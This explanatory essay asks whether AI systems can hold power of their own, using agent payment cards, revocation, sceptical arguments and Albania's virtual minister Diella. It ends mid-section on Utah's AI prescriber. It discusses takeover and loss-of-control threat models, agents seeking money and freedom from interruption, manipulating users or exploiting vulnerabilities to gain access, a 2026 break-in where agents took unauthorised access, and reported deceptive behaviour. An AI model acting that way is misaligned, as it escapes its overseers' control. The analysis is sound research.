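# Whether AI systems can acquire political, military, economic or physical power of their own

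## What it would mean for an AI system to hold power of its own

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems place orders, run software, screen job applicants and drive cars. People disagree about whether such a system could hold political, military, economic or physical power itself, as a minister or a company does, or could only do work for the people and institutions that hold power. Sceptics argue that an AI system, however clever, has only what people let it use. Others reply that people let it use more every year and may find some of that hard to take back. They disagree partly because "power" can mean skill, legal title, money in an account or being obeyed, and a system can have one of these without the rest.

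### AI agents and the means they act through

Most of the systems in dispute are AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a text, and by itself it produces only more text. When its output contains a command, such as a web search or a payment request, other software runs the command and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces the next step. The instruction that starts the process can be very general. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives the example of telling an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The goal still mostly comes from a person. With a driverless car, for example, the passenger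 specifies the destination and the car works out the rest (Chai and Railton, 2025, *Agency in Humans and AI*).

A command has an effect only if something accepts it. An agent can send email, for example, only if somebody has given it access to a mail system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) divides these means into affordances, the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, and permissions, its authorisations to use them. An agent might be able to access a social media site to read posts but have no permission to publish any. It might also have permission to publish but be unable to use it because it has no access to the site.

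For example, Mercury, a US financial technology company, offers businesses a payment card for AI agents. According to Mercury's *Agent cards*, an employee with card-management rights creates the card in the app, marks it as an agent's, and sets a daily, weekly or monthly spending limit. The agent can then retrieve the card details through a programming interface and enter them at an online checkout without human involvement. It cannot raise its own limit or read the numbers of the company's ordinary cards. If it starts buying the wrong things, its owner can immediately freeze or cancel the card, and the agent cannot undo that. The company is responsible for what the agent buys, as it would be for an employee's purchases.

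The trade publication PYMNTS, in *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*, likened the agent to a new hire. The comparison somewhat overstates the agent's independence, because a new hire has her own bank account and can sue if the company doesn't pay her.

### Capability and power

An AI system's power is the means it actually has to change the world, whether money, office, command, machines or people who comply. This differs from its capability, which is what it can do when someone gives it the means. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses a similar notion of power from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. Bales's plainest example is money.

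If the owner cancels the card, the purchasing agent is as capable as before. It can still compare suppliers and spot a bad price, but it can't buy anything until the card is restored. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that an external service can execute an operation that the model could otherwise only describe. High scores on difficult tests are therefore poor evidence of power, since a crude trading script connected to a fund's account moves more money than the best model with no account.

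Capability is different from power but can lead to it, because a capable system may be able to get hold of means that nobody intended it to have. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting further access, or exploit software vulnerabilities to obtain it. A system's initial permissions are therefore only weak evidence of what it will be able to reach a year later.

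### Delegated authority and independent control

The purchasing agent has delegated authority, which is power that an identifiable person or body has granted and can withdraw. Revocation means taking that power back, by cancelling an account or by dismissing, dissolving, disconnecting or replacing the system. Independent control is power that no person or body can withdraw, or can withdraw only with consequences they will not accept.

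Cancelling a card is about the easiest form of revocation. Once the agent has fetched the card number, the number is stored wherever the agent runs, possibly on the AI provider's machines, and Mercury disclaims control over it from then on. Freezing the card still works because the issuer declines the payment, so nobody has to find the agent or get it to cooperate. But freezing the card doesn't undo payments already made. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats reversibility as a property of the task. Anyone can throw away a drafted email, but an executed trade or a deleted database has effects that outlast the permission behind it. The paper therefore calls for stricter limits on tasks that can't be reversed.

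Two changes would bring the agent in the example closer to independent control. First, it also sells goods, takes payment into an account that it alone operates, and uses the proceeds to rent its own servers. Second, its owner dies, and nobody else knows the password. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers who would be responsible for a system of this kind, which could run indefinitely because it earns enough to pay for its servers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a technical remedy for agents that outlive or lose their principal, the person or body they act for. The agent's credentials expire and its software must keep "calling home". If the credentials lapse or the calls stop, every system in the scheme refuses the agent. This should work within the scheme, but a server company outside it could still take the agent's money without checking anything.

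An AI agent might also gain independent control while its owner can still revoke its authority. Suppose an agent has done all the buying for a group of hospitals for six years, the human buyers have left, and the suppliers have rebuilt their ordering around its software. The owner can still cancel the agent's payment card in a second, but the operating theatres would run out of gloves by the end of the week. Whether the agent's authority has become independent control depends on whether the owner would ever accept such shortages, and that depends more on the hospitals and their alternatives than on the software.

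Control in this sense comes in degrees. Stix and colleagues similarly grade loss-of-control events by how many people they hurt and how hard they are to interrupt. Their scale runs from small deviations that are easy to contain, through severe damage that people could contain with great difficulty, to human extinction. But it measures harm, and the hospitals could find it just as hard to stop using an agent that does their purchasing well.

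The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials that let an agent pass on no more access than it received. It also describes a scheme called VERA, in which a shared agent keeps its access after one grant is withdrawn, as long as another independent authorisation remains. This rule is sensible for a tool that several departments use, but it means that no single department can switch the tool off.

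### Office, force, money and physical action

Political power means holding an office whose decisions bind other people, or having influence over those who hold one. An AI system is more likely to have influence than to hold office. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) points to credit scoring, automated hiring and predictive policing, where AI systems in effect make the decisions while people formally keep the final say. The less often those people depart from a system's recommendations, the more power it has.

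An AI system has military power if it commands force, meaning that weapons fire or units move in response to its output. A system does not have this power just because an army uses it. Stix and colleagues contrast a military system that only transliterates archive documents with one in active use for targeting.

Economic power is control over money and property, so whether an AI system holds it depends mainly on whether the system can carry out transactions or only advise on them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) compares a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that carries out market transactions worth millions of dollars. Even if the first is the better judge of the market, someone has to agree to each trade it recommends before the trade happens.

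To act on the physical world, a system needs an effector, meaning anything through which a controller acts physically, such as a motor, a weapon or a person who follows instructions. A system without a body may therefore still be able to act physically through people. Tomašev and colleagues discuss AI systems that delegate tasks to humans, and note that ride-hailing and logistics firms already use software to allocate workers' tasks and set their performance measures.

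Bales distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A company card mostly gives its holder power-to, while office and command give power over people. Neither kind is necessarily sinister. For example, Bales discusses a basketball coach who directs the team with its consent and for its good.

### Legal power and power in fact

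Legal personality is the legal status that lets an entity own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. *How to Count AIs* (2026) treats these abilities as the minimum for the new kind of company it proposes for AI systems, one of several schemes for AI-managed companies. Hadfield and Koh add that, in practice, an AI system that could be sued would need assets of its own that a court could seize.

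The purchasing agent has none of this, and in American law it is not even an agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of the common law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and subject to the other's control. Both parties must be persons, as Powell explains in an article on AI and agency law, and the Restatement regards a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Legally, then, the company bought the printer paper, using the software as its instrument.

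An entity can have legal status without practical power. In 2017 New Zealand granted legal personhood to the Whanganui River, but human guardians make decisions on its behalf. Maritime law similarly lets a court arrest a ship and hear a claim against the ship itself, although people decide where it sails.

Practical power without legal status dates back at least to ancient Rome, where masters let some slaves manage and trade with a fund called the *peculium*. The law counted these slaves as property, and their masters could take the fund back. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) reports that the legal writers Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo see an analogy here for AI. A burglar with a stolen bank password is a cruder example, since the bank's computers carry out the instructions of whoever supplies the right password, and would do the same for a program.

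The appearance of authority can sometimes have the same legal effect as a real grant of it. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, a business that leads a customer to believe that someone is its agent can create an agency relationship even if it never gave that person any authority. The customer's belief must be reasonable and must come from the business's own conduct, not just the supposed agent's word. Courts developed the rule for people, but a supplier is unlikely to ask what an AI agent's instructions were if the agent presents a valid company card. Engineers are trying to make an agent's authority easier to check. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes credentials that let an outsider verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for, and whether it has permission for a particular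 action. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's payment protocol for agents, in which the user signs a mandate cryptographically tied to the particular transaction, alongside rival protocols from Visa and from OpenAI and Stripe.

### Agency as a matter of degree

All of this leaves aside whether an AI system is conscious. Philosophers of artificial agency also set this question aside, by treating agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses five (goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and acting for reasons) and defines them without reference to subjective experience. Efficacy is the closest to power. A system has no efficacy if a person must act on its output, some if it acts while a person supervises and corrects it, and a great deal if it acts on the physical world unaided. A language model gains efficacy when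 somebody connects it to a bank card, so on Dung's account part of a system's agency comes from its surroundings. Chai and Railton use seven capacities and give a robotic vacuum cleaner a modest score.

Timaite and Castelle reject this approach in *Agents without Agency*. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, along with accountability, and that no one can measure it inside a machine. They suspect that describing software as increasingly "agentic" benefits companies that want the software to take the blame. That is a good reason not to let a system's apparent independence influence judgments about who is liable. The dispute matters less for power, since whether a payment goes through doesn't depend on which side is right. Attribution matters more when power consists of being obeyed, because a clerk carries out an order when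 he believes it comes from someone entitled to give it.

### Five questions to ask of any case

The same five questions show what kind of power a system has, whether it holds an office, a weapon or a bank balance. The answers for the purchasing agent are short.

1. Who granted the power? An employee with card-management rights, acting for the company.
2. Who can revoke it? The company, from the app.
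3. What would revocation cost? A few seconds and some delayed orders, unless the company has forgotten how to buy things without the agent.
4. Who is liable? The company, under the card's terms.
5. Which steps still need a person? Creating the card, changing its limit and unfreezing it. Individual purchases do not.

Liability is clear here only because a contract assigns it. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal regimes hold people liable for actions they could not foresee or control, and that the ordinary rules of agency limit a principal's liability to what the agent had actual or apparent authority to do. When the instruction is as loose as "go make $1 million", it is hard to say which actions the principal could foresee or control, or which ones the agent had authority to take.

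Whether a person must approve an AI agent's spending can change with a software update. Stripe, a payments company, offers consumers a digital wallet that agents can draw on. According to Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, a person must currently review each spending request before the agent receives the payment details, but Stripe plans to let users set limits and decide when agents may proceed without asking. Its product for businesses already requires less human review. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* explains that a business can approve or decline every purchase as it happens, but by default it has only two seconds before the card's preset rules decide, which in practice leaves the checking to another program. Stripe suggests that an AI agent can also monitor the transactions and freeze a card that looks suspicious. A business can remove the spending controls altogether for agents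 it trusts with a broad mandate.

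## The argument that AI has capability but no power

Sceptics about AI power argue that AI systems act through money, machines and permissions that belong to people, and that people can decline to hand these over however clever the systems become. For example, even an AI agent whose owner has removed every spending control has a payment card only because somebody issued one. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, uses the argument against predictions of human extinction in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor make it part of a general account of how technologies spread in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

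In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, and doubt only that greater capability must give an AI system more power.

### Mueller's objections to extinction scenarios

Mueller finds three fallacies in scenarios where AI wipes out humanity. The first is unlimited generality, the idea that intelligence is a single all-purpose ability that a machine could keep increasing until it surpassed people at everything. The second is attributing human-like motives to machines, such as a wish to survive or dominate. The third is omnipotence, the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine could achieve any goal.

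The objection most relevant to power is that AI is assumed to be omnipotent. In a well-known thought experiment, for example, an AI system takes over the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. Mueller's objections would apply at every stage of that takeover.

The system needs effectors, meaning equipment that can act on the physical world, because a plan alone can't build a factory. It also needs energy, money and a supply chain of many firms that expect payment for steel, chips and spare parts. As it uses more of these inputs, their prices rise, so each dollar buys less as its needs grow. It must compete for them with other people, some of whom have weapons, and rival AI systems may also oppose it. Somebody must also have built the system, funded it and connected it to the equipment, and the scenarios include no explanation of who did so or why they continued.

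This is a strong objection to the idea of a sudden takeover by one machine, but some of its steps are weaker than others. Rising prices slow down any large buyer, but companies and states have still become very large, and high prices also attract new suppliers. Armed people are an obstacle only if they notice the threat in time and agree that it is one. It is easy to explain who would make the machine's first connections. Firms such as Mercury and Stripe already connect agents to money because customers want the agents to buy things, but nobody has a comparable reason to connect one system to every steelworks on Earth.

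An AI system also needs much less than unlimited power to have independent control. The purchasing system that a group of hospitals could no longer do without had that control with no army or mines of its own.

### Capability and power in *AI as Normal Technology*

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that it matters more than intelligence. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool that adds to the abilities of the people who use it. A 2026 interview with Narayanan on The Ezra Klein Show is titled *Intelligence Isn’t Power*.

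For tools that act for long periods by themselves, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a causal chain in which growing capability may lead to AI systems with more power, and powerful systems may then escape human control. People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, tend to think the link from capability to power is unbreakable, so they concentrate on alignment, the attempt to make a system act as its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather break that link by limiting what even a very capable system can reach.

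One reason Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to do this is that organisations are slow to adopt AI where mistakes have serious consequences. They cite their earlier survey of about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk scoring, most of which relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its accuracy in the tests came partly from cases that doctors already suspected.

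Organisations also try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and nobody would put it in charge of a factory. They acknowledge that a system might behave well only until it had enough power to misbehave, and that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. They regard this as an engineering problem in which testers have an advantage because they can examine a system's internals.

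Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to control AI with methods from engineering and computer security rather than have a person approve every action. They think requiring approval usually fails, because the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins the business. Auditors can instead test a system periodically, monitoring software can call in a person when something looks wrong, and circuit breakers can halt operations when a measurement crosses a set threshold. Under the principle of "least privilege", each program receives only the access its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work, mainly because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth buying.

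Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples show that this doesn't always happen. Driverless car firms with worse safety records did badly, and regulators added to the pressure by threatening to revoke licences. But neither the market nor regulators did much to restrain the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, partly because it is hard to prove which harms the algorithms caused. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that a company could be big enough for its failures to cause widespread damage elsewhere, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. That exclusion is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but it leaves a large gap in any general argument that AI systems won't acquire power.

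### How the position has changed

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that many of the limits on an AI system's power are external to it, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. They argued that this applies even to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. They added that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

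Their statements in 2026 are more conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity, perhaps from recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. He said he took self-improvement seriously but did not worry much about it. The guide had also allowed that the framework might eventually need revision, but only further ahead than people could usefully prepare for.

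In May, Kapoor and Narayanan had made a different qualification in an essay called *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They expect AI to affect jobs gradually because organisations adopt it slowly, but they explained that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. They had human attackers in mind, but the same applies to an AI agent that takes access without being given it. They recommend resilience, meaning many defences spread across society instead of a single barrier around the models.

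By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expected human and organisational change to set the pace. But they wrote that institutions "need serious reforms", and they announced a research organisation whose work would include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. In the organisation's first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

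These changes left the core of the view intact. Its proponents had always called it a prescription as well as a prediction, and the 2026 writings put more weight on the prescription.

### The argument in four premises

Mueller's argument and Narayanan and Kapoor's have different targets, but together they suggest one argument with four premises:

1. AI systems have no aims of their own.
2. They lack the means to act on the world, apart from those that people give them.
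3. People can revoke whatever means AI systems have.
4. People will keep things this way.

Mueller leans more on the first two, and Narayanan and Kapoor on the last two.

The first three premises describe the present well on the whole. A company's AI purchasing agent, for example, pursues a goal the company set and spends the company's money with a card the company can freeze. But there are exceptions. In the break-in of July 2026, AI agents took access that nobody had given them, which is evidence against applying Mueller's account to every system already in use.

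Even if these premises are accurate, they don't show that AI *cannot* acquire power. A new employee who has no keys to the building and can be dismissed tomorrow could still be running the company in twenty years. To reach a conclusion about the future, the sceptic must also assume that people will keep things this way. Even then, the conclusion is only that AI systems will not acquire power as long as people prevent it. The argument therefore depends on how banks, ministries, armies and software companies act in the future, rather than on the limits of machines.

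The premise that people can revoke a system's means matters more than the premise that the system has no aims of its own. If people can always revoke those means, and always do so when they should, it hardly matters whether the system has its own aims. Otherwise, its lack of aims is little reassurance, because people routinely give systems aims, such as telling a trading program to make as much money as it can.

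### Why many aims make power useful

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers the best-known reply to the claim about aims. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki summarise his argument as being about highly capable agents whose objectives could conflict with human interests and whose strategies might favour greater control over their surroundings. Such an agent need not pursue control for its own sake. Money, continued operation and freedom of action help with many tasks, so a system that selects steps to improve its chance of finishing a task may try to secure all three.

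Suppose a hospital tells its AI purchasing agent to keep the shelves full at the lowest cost. A higher spending limit would let the agent buy in bulk, an account with a second supplier would protect it against shortages, and a frozen card would leave the shelves empty. An agent that compares plans by their results could therefore rank those with more access and less risk of interruption higher. It would not need pride or a fear of death to do so. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports a stronger claim from people who expect superintelligence, that most goals such a system might pursue would require abundant resources, including energy and computing infrastructure.

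This largely answers the objection that people are reading human motives into machines, because money's usefulness to a plan doesn't depend on human psychology. The objection still applies to much of the public discussion. Two months after the break-in, Sinha (2026) wrote in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that describing AI systems as rogue synthetic minds distorts understanding and misdirects public concern. Sinha may well be right, but describing the hospital's agent more accurately wouldn't change which plan it selects.

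Carlsmith's argument is conditional, however. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that it doesn't show every capable system must seek power or resist intervention, because that depends on the system and its constraints. If the agent can ask for a higher limit, asking may be the best plan.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI systems are most likely to go wrong when they are trained to maximise a single score over a long period. Their example is a boat-racing program that kept circling to hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. They expect agents built this way to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended situations. That is plausible for the boat, but the prediction relies on the agents being incompetent, so it becomes less convincing as agents improve.

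### Acting without a body

Sienicki and Sienicki answer the objection that "AI has no body" by arguing that a body is only one channel of influence, alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. They cite two research systems, ReAct and Toolformer, in which language models used tools under test conditions. As they acknowledge, neither shows that a model could reliably run critical infrastructure.

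Institutions already carry out written instructions in the physical world. If an AI system sends a valid order to a wholesaler, a warehouse worker packs the boxes and a driver delivers them, and neither has decided to obey an AI. An AI system can also influence people by narrowing the options they choose from. *The Digital Gorilla* likens AI systems that rank, score and filter information to bureaucracies, which produce the knowledge that institutions then act on.

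*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reports the view that a superintelligence would know exactly what to say to make people do what it wanted, so access to email alone would give it vast power. Narayanan and Kapoor predict instead that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interest. They point out that subjects had little at stake in the tests that seem to show otherwise. In one study, some subjects only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others had to give up a £20 bonus to charity. This criticism of the evidence is fair, but it does little to support the claim that AI lacks the means to act. A driver who is paid to deliver boxes isn't acting against his own interest. To act through people, a system needs money or a credible position in an organisation far more than superhuman persuasion.

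Sienicki and Sienicki partly agree with the sceptics, because they treat capability as only one input to a system's effective power. They write that power as *P* = *F*(*c*, *a*, *r*, *d*, *k*; *η*), where *c* is the system's cognitive capabilities, *a* its autonomy, *r* its access to resources, *d* its delegated authority, *k* its coordination with other systems and people, and *η* the surrounding institutions and controls. They don't specify the function *F*, so the formula can't be used to calculate a system's power.

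A sceptic might treat the formula as a multiplication, so that a system with no resources and no authority has no power, however capable it is. Sienicki and Sienicki reject the idea that power requires every factor. A model with no tools can still have large effects if people act on what it writes.

### Revocation in practice

*From Slaves to Synths?*, which compared AI with the slaves who managed money in ancient Rome, doubts that revocation would always work. It argues that licences, liability and sanctions all presume that the state can enforce them, and that a true superintelligence might predict and neutralise any attempt to limit it. A kill switch is therefore "a comfort only while machines remain fallible". This is a problem for anyone who claims that revocation will *always* work, but the argument is about a machine defined as nearly infallible, so it has little bearing on the systems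 that companies use today.

Revocation can also fail for more mundane reasons. Sienicki and Sienicki list six things that affect whether people can interrupt an AI process: whether they can find it, observe what it does, and isolate the relevant parts, whether someone has effective authority to intervene, how far important functions depend on it, and whether an independent fallback exists. An off switch mostly helps with isolation. Extra copies of a system keep a service running during repairs but also make the system harder to stop.

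Freezing a purchasing agent's card does well on all six counts as long as the company can still buy things by hand. In the hospitals whose human buyers had left, it would do well on the first four counts but badly on dependence and fallback. Least privilege, one of the controls Narayanan and Kapoor favour, limits an agent to the access its task requires. It wouldn't help these hospitals, since their agent may already have only that access. They would have to keep some staff who know how to buy supplies such as gloves, and pay them to practise.

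### Whether people will keep control

Revocability therefore costs money to maintain, and the premise that people will keep things as they are holds only if they go on paying. Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic mainly because poorly controlled AI makes costly errors. This gives companies a good reason to control a system that fails visibly, but much less reason to keep alternatives to one that works. As a purchasing system becomes more reliable, keeping human buyers looks more wasteful, and the owner depends more on the system while having less commercial reason to prepare for revocation. Authority could gradually pass to AI systems in this way without anyone deciding that it should.

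Competition makes the problem worse. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that systems in which a person checks every decision tend to lose out to less safe ones. Audits and idle fallbacks cost less than checking every decision, but they still cost money, and a competitor can save it by going without them.

However, institutions do learn, and Sienicki and Sienicki regard the record of aviation, nuclear energy and medicine, all of which developed standards and regulators, as a substantial reason for caution about catastrophic predictions. They frame what remains uncertain as a gap, *G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*), between the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time *t* and society's capacity to understand, limit and interrupt them. This gap can widen even if institutions improve every year, but it can also widen without disaster if the safeguards started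 with a large margin. The two quantities have no common unit, so at present no one can say which of these is happening.

### The demand for evidence at every step

The sceptics can accept most of these replies and still argue that they show only what could happen. To turn a password it has obtained into lasting power, an agent would have to use that access to gain more, avoid or survive detection, keep paying for computers and electricity, and keep its power when people tried to remove it. Success at one step is poor evidence of success at the next, which people may defend much better.

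Sienicki and Sienicki, who take catastrophic risk seriously, apply the same rule to their own diagrams of how a failure might spread: "Each arrow requires a separate empirical or theoretical argument." They also distinguish large-scale disruption from permanent loss of control, because people may recover from disruption.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and research could reveal whether it is. They liken it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and the 2% reflected the limits of the astronomers' measurements, so further observation could settle the question and did. The risk of nuclear war, by contrast, depends on events that no amount of observation now would settle. But not knowing whether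 a risk is zero is no evidence that it is zero, and the astronomers had to keep observing the asteroid to find out whether it would hit.

Sceptics also need evidence for their forecast that people will keep control. That forecast covers every organisation that uses AI agents, for as long as it uses them, and a good record in driverless cars is weak evidence about armies or hospitals. The more either side claims, the more evidence it needs. An AI system would have to complete many steps to gain permanent control over humanity, and there is no direct evidence for most of them. A program would need far fewer steps to keep a little money and pay for its own server, and an investigator could check each one.

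## Public office: Albania's virtual minister and Utah's AI prescriber

Some people have the legal power to change what others may or must do. A minister can sign a road contract into effect, and a doctor's signature allows a pharmacist to dispense a prescription medicine. Two governments have recently given AI systems roles close to these. Albania named one a minister, though public evidence suggests it has nothing to decide. Utah lets another, which has no official title, prescribe acne treatments.

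### Albania's virtual minister

Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal. On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet who would take charge of public procurement, the state's buying of goods and works. Albania has a long history of corruption in tenders, in which firms bid for these contracts, and Rama promised that tenders would become "100% incorruptible".

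The legal documents gave Diella a more modest role. President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama by decree the next day, and Article 2 made the prime minister responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of a Ministry of Artificial Intelligence called Diella. A second decree, on 15 September, named sixteen ministers, but Diella was not one of them, according to Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. The president's office said Article 2 simply gave Rama "a specific function". When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post, according to CP24's *Albania’s leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025).

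He had reason to be careful. In DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the lawyer Sokol Hazizaj objects that Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, meaning a human being who can deliberate, vote and bear responsibility. On 18 September, parliament watched a video in which Diella, in traditional costume, said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. The government's programme still passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber, according to Semini's *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (2025).

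Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party then asked the Constitutional Court to strike out Article 2 of the first decree and one sentence of the second. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or in statute. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected their request by a majority. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) printed the announcement, in which the judges considered three grounds on which they might have heard the case:

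- They can review general rules made by state bodies. But Article 2 affected only the prime minister and created no new powers or structures, so it was not a general rule.
- They can settle disputes over powers between branches of the state. But the 39 members were not a party to any such dispute, and none had directly harmed them.
- They can review whether an official is eligible for office. But they found no official here to review, whatever the decrees called Diella.

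The opposition lost partly because the court agreed with it that Diella was not a minister. The court published its full judgment on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the judges called Diella an instrument for processing data in public procurement, with no rights of its own and no capacity to act independently in law. They also found that Diella has no ministry in the legal sense, because there is no organisational structure, separate assets or legal responsibility. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck out the provisions as unconstitutional.

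The majority left the decrees in force and did not rule on whether a ministry may let software pick the winner of a tender. But it did state the principle that using a technological tool cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace" public powers. If later courts apply that principle to a tender, an official would have to take responsibility for the decision, and the contracting authority could not defend the award by saying that Diella had chosen the winner.

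### What Diella decides in a tender

There is no public evidence that Diella has ever scored, rejected or awarded a bid. Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, told DW in October 2025 that it was "just a chatbot", and the government had published nothing about its training data, its code or the people supervising it. When Shehu interviewed him again four months later for *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026), he had still seen no sign of autonomous decisions. In August 2026 Rama was still saying that Diella would *eventually* help evaluate tenders. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), the government said that Diella's decisions would be auditable but had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders.

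The plans became somewhat more definite in November 2026. At a forum in Paris, Rama repeated that he wanted public procurement to run entirely on AI, according to 24 Orë's *IA do të jetë ndryshim loje”, Rama nga Parisi* (2026). A week later he presented a new centralised procurement system in which AI is meant to analyse risk, according to Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026). Diella, which the Albanian press still calls the virtual minister, introduced the reform in a video message. Kokonozi (2026) reports in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that Diella is meant to help businesses use the system and that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will soon join it.

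Answering bidders' questions is clerical work, and an analysis of risk is advice. Officials might stop questioning that advice, but they might also stop questioning a program with no name, face or costume, so the title adds nothing to Diella's power over tenders. The title has attracted attention, however. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the opposition ended up debating an avatar instead of the government's legitimacy and programme. If he is right, Diella has been politically useful to Rama.

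### The agency behind the minister

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which manages the Albanian state's databases and computer systems, built Diella and oversees it. In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court ordered house arrest and other measures against senior AKSHI officials. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. The director and deputy director face charges, as do two owners of technology companies. IntelliNews, drawing on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reported that the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. As of August 2026 prosecutors had indicted nobody, and the tenders under suspicion did not include the one for Diella.

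Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. An incorruptible program would have been little help, because if firms with better bids have already withdrawn out of fear, software can evaluate the remaining bids fairly and still choose the criminals' firm. Whoever maintains the software can also change its criteria. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, warns that putting such a system in charge of procurement "opens the gates to corruption on a new scale" (Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*). That forecast depends on Diella getting a role it doesn't yet have, but it rightly directs attention to the people with access to the program.

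Diella has the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha. Bisha says she signed a contract in December 2024 allowing the e-Albania chatbot to use them for one year, and that nobody told her the chatbot would become a minister. She has sued the government for €1 million and asked an administrative court to suspend the use of her likeness in the meantime. The government says her claim has no basis. If the court grants the suspension, the government could give Diella a new face and voice and keep it as minister.

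Removing Diella altogether would be nearly as easy. The decree makes Rama responsible for it, so he could switch it off or use it for something else. Tenders would continue, and the main consequence would be embarrassment. Diella has at most delegated authority, and so far very little of it.

### Utah's AI prescriber

In the United States, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a licensed practitioner. Each state licenses its own doctors and punishes people who practise medicine without a licence. An AI system cannot apply for a licence, so its recommendation of a drug normally has no legal force.

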